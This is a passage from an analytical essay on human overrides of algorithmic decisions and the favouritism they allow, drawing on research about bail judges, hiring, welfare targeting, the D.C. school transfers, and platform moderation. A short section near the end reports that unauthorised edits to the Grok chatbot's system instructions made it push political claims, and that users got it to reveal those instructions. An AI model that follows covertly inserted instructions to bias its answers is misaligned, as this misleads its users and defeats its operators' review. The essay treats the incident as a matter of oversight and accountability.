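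The experiments don't show exactly how much suspicion would cancel the benefit of an override, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose an override raises the fairness rating by 0.20 points for each applicant who trusts the caseworker and lowers it by 0.35 points for each one who suspects her. If *s* is the share who suspect her, the average change is 0.20 × (1 – *s*) – 0.35 × *s*, which is zero when *s* is about 36%. The first figure is the gap between the last two columns in the table above, and the second is the drop that Chugunova and Luhan observed when they revealed the paintings. The two figures come from different countries and tasks, so the 36% is only an illustration, but it shows how a city could lose acceptance by adding an override even if most applicants trusted its staff.

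Distrust can affect what people do as well as how they answer questions. In their working paper, Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment by Bai and colleagues at a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Some workers got their lists of items to collect from a human manager and others from a computer terminal. Those with the terminal thought the lists were fairer and collected items almost 20% more efficiently. The workers may have been thinking that a manager can give the easy lists to friends.

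### Letting a village rank its own poor

Most participants in these experiments imagined a decision or divided a few euros. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the Indonesian government on a programme that paid real money to poor households, and measured accuracy, satisfaction and favouritism in the same study.

The government had good reason to worry about acceptance. From 2005 it had run a much larger cash programme, which reached about 19 million households. Officials worked with neighbourhood leaders to list candidates and then applied a formula. The World Bank estimated that 45% of the money went to households that weren't poor and that 47% of poor households received nothing. People protested against the lists, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part.

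The experiment covered 640 small communities in three provinces, with 54 households each on average. Each beneficiary household would receive a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3), slightly more than a labourer earned in a day. Alatas and colleagues randomly assigned each community to one of three ways of choosing the beneficiaries.

In the first, government surveyors recorded 49 facts about every household, such as the material of its walls and whether it owned a motorbike. A formula used these facts to predict how much each household consumed, and those with the lowest predicted consumption received the money. The formula explained only about half of the variation in consumption, so it missed much that neighbours might know. For example, it could rate a family with a large house as comfortable even if the family had just lost its income to illness.

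In the second, the residents decided. A facilitator hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest household and the other for the poorest. He held up cards with households' names, in random order, and asked where each belonged on the string. About 45% of households attended, and a meeting took 1.7 hours on average. The facilitator read out the final ranking so that people could object, and the government promised not to interfere with it.

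The third was a hybrid. Residents ranked everyone in the same way, but surveyors then visited the lowest-ranked households, one and a half times as many as there were payments, and the formula determined which of them were paid. The formula could therefore overturn the humans' choice, the reverse of an ordinary override. This was meant to use the villagers' private information while limiting their power to favour anyone.

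Alatas and colleagues counted an error whenever a poor household missed the payment or a household that wasn't poor received it. They defined poverty as consumption below about $2 a day per person, adjusted for local prices. The formula had the lowest error rate. The rates for the meetings and the hybrid were each about 3 percentage points higher, or a tenth more than the formula's. The methods that involved residents were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poorest, and for a typical programme the differences between methods would have had no significant effect on the poverty rate.

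Residents were nevertheless more satisfied when their village had ranked its own households. After staff posted the list of beneficiaries in public places and left out complaint cards, these villages returned 60% fewer complaints than villages where the formula was used. Their residents also wanted fewer changes to the list, and staff had much less trouble handing out the money. This may have been worth a few extra errors to the government, which had seen officials refuse to take part rather than defend its lists.

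The researchers thought powerful residents might steer money to friends and relatives, which economists call elite capture. They tested for this by opening half of the ranking meetings to everyone and restricting the other half to at most seven people chosen by the local head, typically teachers, religious leaders and other figures of authority. The error rates were the same in both. Relatives of the elite were no more likely to receive money when residents did the ranking than when the formula decided. In fact, leaders and their relatives were much less likely to be on the residents' list, whatever their income.

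Most of the extra errors came instead from a disagreement about what poverty is. Villagers considered a widow's household poorer than its consumption implied, for example, because they gave more weight to how much a household could earn. Their rankings matched people's assessments of their own welfare more closely than the formula's did. A departure from the formula is therefore not necessarily a mistake or a favour.

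Fatigue also affected the residents' rankings. At the start of a meeting, residents identified the poor more accurately than the formula did, but they became less accurate as they ranked more cards. Even with its extra check, the hybrid was no more accurate than the residents' ranking alone, and it cost the most, at $166 per village compared with $146 for the formula and $65 for the meeting.

### What a housing office can borrow from the villages

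The result is encouraging about human judgement, but it's only indirect evidence about overrides, because none of the three methods let one official look at the formula's ranking and move one family up. Residents ranked everyone together with an outside facilitator in the room, so anyone who tried to rank a cousin as poorer did so in front of neighbours who knew the cousin. Even the small elite meetings involved several people, whereas the city's caseworker can type "exceptional need" alone at her desk.

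The villagers may have been more satisfied because the process was open, because they took part, or because the list matched their own idea of poverty. When a single official can override decisions, the process will be open and involve applicants only if the office designs it that way, and the decisions will match applicants' views only if the official shares them.

The stakes were also lower. Local leaders had little to gain by offending their neighbours over three dollars, whereas a subsidised flat can be worth a great deal every year. Alatas and colleagues reply that the sum mattered to people there. A few months earlier, more than 20 people had died in a crush when a wealthy Indonesian offered 30,000 rupiah to anyone who came. This is reasonable evidence that people cared about the money, but it doesn't settle whether local leaders would have shown the same restraint over larger monthly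 payments.

The villagers also knew one another. In a community of 54 households, most people at the meeting could say who had lost a job or fallen ill. Applicants for housing in a large city are mostly strangers, so they couldn't rank each other well and would be worse at noticing when someone had been favoured.

A later Indonesian trial, in 600 villages, added self-targeting, a method that relies less on other people's judgement. People who consider themselves poor come forward, and officials then verify their claims. *Targeting the poor*, a report by an overlapping team (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues), found that self-targeting reached poorer beneficiaries than the formula did and cost less to administer. Deciding whether to apply lets a family act on what it knows about its own situation, without giving a neighbour or an official the power to choose between families.

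## Do honest overrides improve decisions?

Honest overrides often make decisions worse. In a study of bail judges in an American city, about nine in ten chose less accurately than the algorithm they could override, while the rest did better. Results are better in some other settings, mainly where people knew something relevant that the algorithm didn't.

Such private information is the best reason for an override, but also the easiest way to disguise a favour, because other people can't readily check it. If the caseworker says she saw damp in Vera's kitchen, her manager must either take her word for it or go and look. Whether the city should accept that risk depends partly on how well honest caseworkers use what they know. Sele and Chugunova's participants made forecasts slightly worse by changing them, but they had no private information.

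### Judges who overrode a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 decisions by 62 judges about whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. The law directed the judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or getting arrested again.

An algorithm scored each defendant on facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended jail for the riskiest 16%. Judges could override it for any reason. They released 54% of the people it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of the rest, overriding 18% of its recommendations overall.

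Some judges are stricter than others, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to avoid mistaking strictness for skill. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskiest would do exactly as well as it did on this test, even if she used a different cutoff for release.

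By this measure, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The misconduct rate among the people judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. That estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges.

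These percentages describe judges rather than overrides. A judge who did worse overall may still have made some excellent exceptions.

### The people who stayed in jail

Comparing a judge's decisions with an algorithm's is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 commit misconduct. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 whom the judge released and 10 whom she jailed. Suppose 9 of those 70 committed misconduct. Since nobody knows how many of the other 10 would have, the algorithm's total could be anywhere from 9, which is better than the judge's 14, to 19, which is worse.

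Simple assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved do little to show how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share is 98% if all the defendants would have behaved well, and zero if all would have committed misconduct.

Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned a judge more or less by chance. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, after allowing for shift timing, but release rates ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. If one judge released nearly all of her defendants who scored below some cut-off, their misconduct rate is a good estimate for everyone below that cut-off, including the people whom stricter judges jailed.

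Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released. They fitted a straight line to the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For defendants with any score, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this at different cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate they needed.

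The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction beyond the most lenient judge. The extension is usually short, because at the lower scores at least one judge generally released everyone. The researchers also tried stopping the line at the most lenient judge and considering the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

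If the estimate is right, releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, which was 15.9% under the judges. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it. But the lower rate suggests that the people the judges jailed were, on average, no riskier than the people they released.

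The results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the results can't be explained by judges caring more about preventing violence than about missed court dates. These checks wouldn't reveal a judge who was helping a friend, but favours are unlikely to explain the results of nine judges in ten.

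### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so the differences between judges weren't just luck. Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were very likely to be doing worse than the algorithm from the rest. Those judges raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points, while the rest lowered it by an average of 1.5.

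The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and the two groups had similar experience and politics. Judges with a past career in law enforcement were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other characteristic clearly predicted performance. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them, because the estimates of individual judges' performance were generally too imprecise.

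Both groups treated the facts that went into the algorithm's score in much the same way, but they used the rest of the file differently. Weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

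Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

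All the judges had access to some private information, then, but it wasn't much, and most of them used it badly. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant nothing. A caseworker who has visited an applicant at home knows much more, so we shouldn't assume that the 90% figure applies to her.

### Managers who hired against a test

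Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar problem at 15 firms that used an online test to hire for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half the workers left within about 99 days, after the firm had paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter, even though managers could ignore it.

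For each hire, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant the manager passed over. Suppose three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made two exceptions, because she hired the yellow ahead of two greens. The most she could have made is six, by hiring both yellows ahead of all three greens, so her exception rate is one third. The average rate across the firms was 22%.

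Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job stays about 6% shorter. The result should have been the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful.

Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired at the same place in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red did, and yellows roughly 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, although that estimate is imprecise. Hoffman and colleagues could measure hourly output for a quarter of hires, and among these they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

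The main weakness is that the data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow because every green had turned her down would seem to have made an exception. But the pattern was the same when the researchers looked only at groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

Frequent overriding was a bad sign among these managers, but among the bail judges it didn't indicate how skilled they were. A housing office therefore can't tell from an override rate alone whether its caseworkers are improving decisions.

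### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a computer fault at the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A tool introduced in August 2016 gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. If the score for the risk that a child would need to leave home was 18 or more, the default was to investigate, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

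For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect data. The county discovered the error only later. The researchers calculated the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

They could do this because they had heard the call and could look through the same records themselves. A worker who saw a history of earlier reports had reason to doubt a score that looked too low for that family.

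A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data. Most of the errors were small, and the study doesn't show that workers could improve on the model when it was working properly. The bail study addressed that harder question. But automated systems do receive bad data, and a fully automated hotline would have acted on every wrong score.

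In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that, according to the vast majority of research, people can't reliably do what these policies expect. The Allegheny result is an exception, perhaps because the call workers knew a lot about each case and the errors were of a kind they could check.

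### College advisers and tax inspectors

At Georgia State University, software warned advisers about students at risk of falling behind, and the advisers decided how to respond. This discretion is broader than an override, but it raises the same question about private information. In a randomised trial, students whose advisers followed an intensive programme built around these warnings earned better grades, and more of them graduated. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed.

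Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in the programme and recorded what they did at each one, choosing from a list of 20 actions such as correcting a schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers tested whether each action was related to how students later did, after accounting for the facts an algorithm could have used. If it was, the adviser may have been acting on something else she knew. Five kinds of action showed such a relationship, and from this the researchers estimate that in about two thirds of their actions, the advisers "plausibly" used such knowledge to target the right students. In their notes, the advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances.

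Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing this test is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it. An adviser who gave extra help to students she liked could also pass, if those students were going to do better anyway. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's 11 institutions where the programme had significant benefits, so its advisers or students may have been unusual.

An experiment in Senegal compared human and algorithmic choices more directly. Tax inspectors there had long chosen which firms to audit. Before the results were in, Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr wrote in *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (2019) that using the inspectors' private information could be valuable but "opens the door to discrimination". Inspectors then selected half of a year's audits, and an algorithm selected the other half by looking for anomalies and inconsistencies in firms' tax records.

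In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues report that the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors' and were less cost-effective. Officials were also 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, but this can't easily account for the whole difference in detected evasion. Even if the 89% figure includes audits that nobody carried out, they could explain the whole gap only if the inspectors had completed just about a fifth of their own selections.

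The project's estimates have changed a good deal. In an earlier draft, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) reported that both methods uncovered equivalent rates of evasion, but that inspectors found more in total because they picked larger firms. Another abstract by Brockmeyer reports that the two methods detected similar amounts, and that the algorithm's audits were faster and needed less manpower. All three versions are consistent with inspectors having useful knowledge about firms in a country with poor data, but the 89% figure is not a settled measure of its value.

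The algorithm didn't reduce corruption either, possibly because it changed only how firms were chosen for audit. Officials still carried out the audits, and an official who wants a bribe can ask for one then. Similarly, if the invented city took away the caseworker's override, she could still tick the illness box.

### Unfairness without intent

Even an honest person can override automated decisions unevenly. For example, she may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person the decision is about. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) calls this selective adherence.

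Suppose the city's formula gives two applicants too few points for illness. The caseworker finds the first score surprising, checks the file and corrects it. The second applicant belongs to a group that she thinks tends to exaggerate its problems, so the low score seems right to her and she leaves it alone. Her one override was justified, but the second applicant is still worse off because she didn't correct both scores.

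Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, and the effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find the effect. They think officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a scandal, shortly before the repeat test, over the Dutch tax authorities' use of an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk in childcare benefit claims. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public for other reasons, such as their training, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

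De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of American courts in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. These overrides contributed to a wider racial gap in incarceration after the courts introduced the risk-scoring tool. By contrast, they found that the tool used in Allegheny County neither significantly widened nor narrowed existing disparities.

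### When overrides help

Overrides are most likely to help when the person has private information relevant to the decision. The hotline workers had heard the call, and the college advisers met each student about ten times on average over four years. Angelova and colleagues cite similar evidence from medicine, where an algorithm's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

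People also need to find out how their decisions turned out, and many don't. The hiring managers generally didn't supervise the workers they had chosen, so they had little chance to learn that the workers they hired as exceptions left sooner. A bail judge may hear about a defendant who commits a crime after she releases him, but she can't learn that someone she jailed would have caused no trouble. If she learns only from the mistakes she can see, she will probably become too strict. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on released defendants who commit misconduct. This might help judges recognise the facts that matter, but they still wouldn't learn which defendants they had jailed unnecessarily.

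Public pressure is a poor substitute for feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to jail high-risk defendants. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behaviour.

Finally, overrides probably work better when each person has few cases. Time pressure may make people rely too heavily on a system's advice, and the Indonesian villagers became less accurate as they ranked more households. The Georgia State programme had three advisers at a time for 520 students, which gave the advisers time to meet students repeatedly. But none of these studies varied the number of cases per person while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than the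 evidence for private information.

The city's caseworker may have plenty of private information, but giving her feedback is harder than giving it to a judge, because housing has no obvious equivalent of a missed court date. Her office could at least check a few months later whether the needs she recorded were real. If Vera's father did come home in a wheelchair, she was right about him. To find out whether she was right to put Vera first, the office would also have to visit some of the applicants she left where they were.

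## How do individuals use human intervention to favour particular people?

Officials and employees have favoured people at all four points where a human can intervene. Some changed a result directly, while others steered a case to particular staff, altered the data or edited the rules. Abolishing overrides prevents only direct changes to results, and the documented cases suggest that at least some people would then use one of the other three methods.

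The fullest public record of people using overrides to do favours comes from Washington, D.C., where the head of the public schools could give a child a place outside the admissions lottery.

### Places outside the lottery

Every child in Washington has a right to attend the public school assigned to their home address. Families who want a different one enter a lottery called My School DC, which also covers nearly all of the city's charter schools. In 2015, 1,302 children applied for 93 places at Capitol Hill Montessori at Logan, according to the local news site DCist, so about 7% could get in.

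The chancellor, who runs the school system, could bypass the lottery by granting a "discretionary transfer". City regulations required the chancellor to determine that the transfer would both be "in the best interests of the student" and "promote the overall interests of the ..." (D.C. Office of the Inspector General, *Significant Activity Report*, 2018).

Almost any child might benefit from a better school, so the first condition excludes hardly anyone. The second is difficult to apply to a single child, because giving her a place means that somebody on the waiting list doesn't get one. Neither condition required the chancellor to compare one family's request with another's.

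Kaya Henderson was chancellor from 2010 to 2016. The city's inspector general investigated the requests she received during the 2015 lottery season and found that she gave preferential treatment to seven of the ten people who asked. The investigation didn't cover her other years, so it can't show whether 2015 was typical. The numbers were small compared with US organ allocation, where overrides became routine.

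DCist reports that a city council member described the seven as two of the mayor's appointees, a school principal, a former elected official, the head of a nonprofit that worked with the schools, a former member of President Obama's staff, and a former classmate of Henderson's.

Henderson turned down a deaf immigrant from Vietnam who wanted her daughter to attend a school where the girl could practise sign language. According to DCist, she also refused a teacher who wanted her child near the school where she taught, and the director of a city agency, so a senior public post evidently didn't guarantee success.

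These refusals make the finding much more persuasive. A sympathetic reader could probably think of a good reason for each of the seven transfers, just as there might be one for moving Vera up the housing list. It's harder to explain why a former classmate's child passed the same test that the deaf woman's daughter failed. The files may have contained an explanation, but the inspector general published only a short description of the case, apparently to protect the children.

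### The chancellor's defence

Henderson said she had made very few discretionary placements, all in extraordinary circumstances, and that the inspector general had shown "only that they were discretionary". According to Education Next, she told investigators she hadn't handed out places "like candy". She understood how the placements might look, but believed she had the discretion to put any student in any school in the system.

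The regulation's wording gives her some support, because it left the decision to her alone and didn't define a child's interests or specify how strong they had to be. DCist points out that what she did was not illegal.

But she also openly told investigators that she had given special treatment to officials' children. When they asked about her help for the city administrator, who earned $295,000 a year, she said that D.C. officials "do not necessarily get paid as much as we should". A parent's salary has no bearing on what a child needs from a school. The second condition doesn't constrain anyone much, because one could stretch it to cover even this reason by arguing that the school system gains when the city's senior officials are content.

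The D.C. Board of Ethics and Government Accountability reprimanded Henderson in October 2017. In its notice, *K. Henderson Negotiated Disposition* (2017), the board wrote that she "gave the appearance of failing to act impartially" by granting some families' transfers over others'. Shimshock, in *DC Schools Chancellor Gets Out Of Corruption Scandal With Slap On Wrist*, cites a Washington Post report that the board also accepted she had not intended to break the city's code of conduct.

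### The parents who asked

The inspector general concluded that Henderson had misused her authority, but left the parents' names out of the report because he didn't find them at fault (Nuckols, 2017).

One of them was Courtney Snowden, a deputy mayor, whose son received a place at Capitol Hill Montessori. She said she had pursued "an option available to every parent". David Grosso, who chaired the council's education committee, replied that a high-level official has "more access to the chancellor, and therefore it's not fair".

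They could both be right. Any parent was allowed to ask, but such an exception favours people who know it exists and can reach the person who grants it. Nobody has to offer a bribe or even hint at one. Investigating the people who ask will therefore often reveal nothing improper, because it is the official who favours some of them when answering their requests.

The inspector general included the city administrator, Rashad Young, among the parents who had received transfers. Mayor Muriel Bowser insisted that the lottery had matched his children with the school they attended, and the inspector general's office said it would "correct a misstatement". According to the full report, which The Washington Post then obtained, the lottery had offered Young's children places at Murch Elementary, but he missed the enrolment deadline, and Henderson authorised a transfer that let them attend.

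The mayor was right about the match, but the children still needed the chancellor to waive a deadline before they could use it. If this was a favour, comparing the lottery's results with the school's register would not have revealed it.

### A ban, and a way around it

In May 2017 Bowser suspended discretionary transfers for 30 days. Under her new rule, both the chancellor and any city official who wanted such a transfer would have to consult the ethics board first.

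Henderson's successor, Antwan Wilson, issued a stricter policy in June. D.C. Public Schools' *Discretionary Out-of-Boundary Transfers Policy* limited transfers to "extenuating and unique circumstances" and set up a committee to advise the chancellor. The committee had to consider how many children were waiting for the school and whether only that school could meet the child's particular needs, a criterion the deaf mother could have cited.

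The city's June policy went further than consultation and told staff to reject any request from a current or former public official. In July the mayor issued an order confirming the ban. Wilson wrote to Grosso that the rules would limit "even the appearance of favoritism", according to The Washington Times (2018).

That autumn, Wilson's own daughter moved to a school that had 639 students on its waiting list.

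She had entered the lottery earlier that year and won a place at Duke Ellington, a selective arts school, but she was unhappy there. Wilson told investigators he didn't want to pressure a principal who worked for him. He therefore asked his superior, Jennifer Niles, the deputy mayor for education, what the family could do. Niles phoned Jane Spence, who ran the city's secondary schools and reported to Wilson. Niles said she told Spence to follow all the rules and make sure there was no undue influence.

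Spence got the impression that she had to fix the problem quickly. She phoned Wilson's wife. After the family decided that their daughter should leave Duke Ellington, Spence asked where they wanted her to go, and they chose Wilson High School (the shared name is a coincidence). Spence asked a coordinator to arrange the transfer, and he recalled her describing the task as a "high priority and high profile project". Neither of them normally dealt with transfers, and Spence didn't know the new policy.

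She told investigators that anybody would think it "a special circumstance" if the deputy mayor called about your boss's child. She answered "Absolutely" when they asked whether the girl had received preferential treatment.

Nobody had used the procedure that the city had just tightened, which required the chancellor's signature and would have automatically rejected his family. Instead, Niles's phone call sent the case to someone who handled it only because of whose child it was. In the invented city, Vera's file might similarly go to a senior manager who has never ranked an applicant and knows only that Vera is the director's niece.

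The D.C. Office of the Inspector General found no evidence that Wilson, Niles or Spence intended to bypass the rules, but concluded that their intervention had given the family preferential treatment and violated the city's policies. The girl would have met the criteria for another kind of transfer, but none of the three contacted the Student Placement Office, which handled those transfers and would have decided whether she could go to Wilson High. The family may therefore have been entitled to a transfer, but not to their choice of school.

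The transfer became public in February 2018. Niles resigned, and Wilson admitted that his actions had not complied with the policy. He withdrew his daughter from the school and soon lost his job too. DCist's *Ethics Board Reprimands Ex-D.C. Deputy Mayor of Education* reports that the ethics board later censured Niles, though she denied breaking the law.

It remains unclear how much Mayor Bowser knew. Wilson said he had told her about the transfer in October 2017, and Niles remembered him mentioning the new school as "small talk" before a meeting. Bowser said she learned of it only when the inspector general began to investigate, as the local radio station WTOP also reported.

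If the inspector general is right about everyone's intentions, nobody planned to evade the ban, so the case is weaker evidence that people will deliberately look for another route when they lose an override. It is perhaps more worrying in another way, because Wilson's position influenced the decision even though he took steps to stay out of it, and a ban on overrides can't stop a subordinate from guessing what her boss would like.

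### Who gets a second look

Some organisations design their systems to send certain people's cases to a human reviewer. Under a programme called cross-check, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a list of accounts whose posts receive extra human review. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its decisions about content, examined the programme in 2022. When Meta's systems identify a post as breaking the rules, they usually remove it at once, but if its author is on the list, the post stays up until a person has reviewed it. These reviewers can apply exceptions and consider context, which reviewers of ordinary users' posts usually can't.

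Meta says its cross-check system is meant to avoid removing posts by mistake. Clegg (2021), in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, gives the examples of journalists reporting from conflict zones and activists drawing attention to violence. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, so even 99% accuracy would mean a million errors a day.

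The Board nevertheless concluded that Meta had selected the listed users largely according to its business interests. Meta had clear criteria for including business partners and government leaders, but less clear ones for journalists and civil society groups. Reviewing a listed user's post took more than five days on average, and the post stayed visible during that time. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* reports that one post waited 222 days. It also quotes a confidential 2019 review in which Facebook's own staff found that favouritism towards listed users was widespread and "not publicly defensible".

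Whether this counts as favouritism depends on which rules we apply. An employee who listed an important advertiser may have been following internal policy, even though Meta's public rules treated everyone alike. An employee who listed a friend would have been breaking both the internal policy and the public rules. In either case, adding an account once protects all of its later posts, whereas an ordinary override would help with only one post.

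Clegg says that Meta now lets fewer employees add people to the list and reviews the list every year. The Board also wanted at least two employees to take part in every addition. Meta replied that this would divert staff from urgent work, and offered audits and quality checks instead.

Some TikTok employees could intervene more directly, using a "heating" button to override the algorithm that decides which videos people see. The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral* explains that an employee entered the number of views a video should get, and the system made sure it got them. TikTok confirmed the button existed and said it served to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators", according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral*.

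Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) first reported, citing former employees, that TikTok often used heating to court influencers and brands. According to internal documents, heated videos made up about 1 to 2% of the videos people saw each day. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* recounts that some employees had reportedly broken the rules by heating their own or their spouses' accounts. That claim depends on what sources told Forbes, but if it is true, this was a simple case of favouritism.

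The people who lose out would also find the favouritism very difficult to notice. In Washington, 639 students at least knew that they were waiting for a place. A video creator who loses viewers because someone intervened to favour their own husband sees only a lower viewer count, which could have many innocent causes.

### Changing the answers

People who control the data can also favour someone, even if they have no power over the result or the routing. Colombia is the best-known example. In the 1990s the government introduced a poverty score to decide who could receive subsidised health insurance and other benefits. Local authorities interviewed households about their living conditions, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100, with the poorest households near zero. The threshold for many programmes was 47.

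Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, looked for manipulation in the distribution of these scores. Real poverty does not change abruptly at 47, so if interviewers recorded honest answers, there should be about as many households just above the threshold as just below it. At first there was no jump at the threshold. Around the time that local officials received the formula, a sharp one appeared, with far more households scoring just low enough to qualify.

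The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using the benefits to win votes. Some politicians had timed the interviews around elections even before they had the formula. But the pattern doesn't show which families received help or who changed a particular answer. An interviewer might have felt sorry for a family that was only slightly too well off to qualify, and some households probably lied.

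Knowing the formula seems to have made the manipulation more precise. An official who has it can work out which answer to change, rather than recording a family as poorer and hoping that works. Meta gives a similar reason for not publishing its detailed criteria for cross-check, saying that publication could make the system "more vulnerable to manipulation". This is a fair argument, but secrecy also makes it harder for anyone else to spot favours by insiders, who know the criteria anyway.

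Loan officers have done much the same thing by trial and error. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studied a European bank that approved loans only if an applicant's score passed a cut-off. The officers had no discretion over that decision, but they entered the data, and the bank paid them according to how much they lent.

Suppose a loan applicant needs 60 points and gets 58. The loan officer can enter a slightly higher income, perhaps by counting some overtime pay, and run the score again. Berg and colleagues found that officers did this more often when the score fell just below the cut-off. After the bank moved the cut-off, they did it more often for scores just below the new one.

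Applicants whose scores took more attempts were more likely to default on their loans, which we wouldn't expect if the officers had mostly been fixing errors. Some of the changes may still have been honest corrections, because an officer has more reason to look for a typing error when an applicant narrowly fails.

The officers were probably trying to increase their own pay rather than help particular borrowers, so this is manipulation more than favouritism, but the same method would work for favouring a relative.

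### Editing the instructions

Changing the rules can affect every case at once. In 2025, xAI, an artificial intelligence company founded by Elon Musk, twice blamed the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok, on unauthorised edits to the written instructions that the company adds to every conversation. Anyone who can edit these instructions can influence Grok's answers to all its users.

In February, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process to make an unauthorised change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

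The February instruction benefited two named people, one of whom owned a large part of the company. xAI's statement is the only evidence that nobody in charge approved either edit, and outsiders can't easily check it. The instructions were easier to check, because users could get Grok to reveal them, and after the May incident xAI said it would publish them.

Grok wasn't allocating homes or loans, so nobody lost a place in a queue. But if an organisation used a similar chatbot to sort job applications or summarise housing files, someone could favour a particular applicant by adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions. A caseworker who saw only the finished summary would have no reason to suspect this.

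### Does removing the override remove favouritism?

Suppose a scandal leads the invented city to end its caseworkers' power to override the housing list. A caseworker who wants to help her cousin Vera can still tick the illness box, or ask a colleague who tends to be generous to assess Vera's health.

The cases above show that people use these other routes. The bank's officers had no override and changed the data instead. In Washington, an official's child got a place through a phone call despite a ban on transfers for officials. Customs officials in Madagascar interfered with the system that randomly assigned inspectors to shipments. In Senegal, corruption didn't fall when an algorithm chose some of the tax audits.

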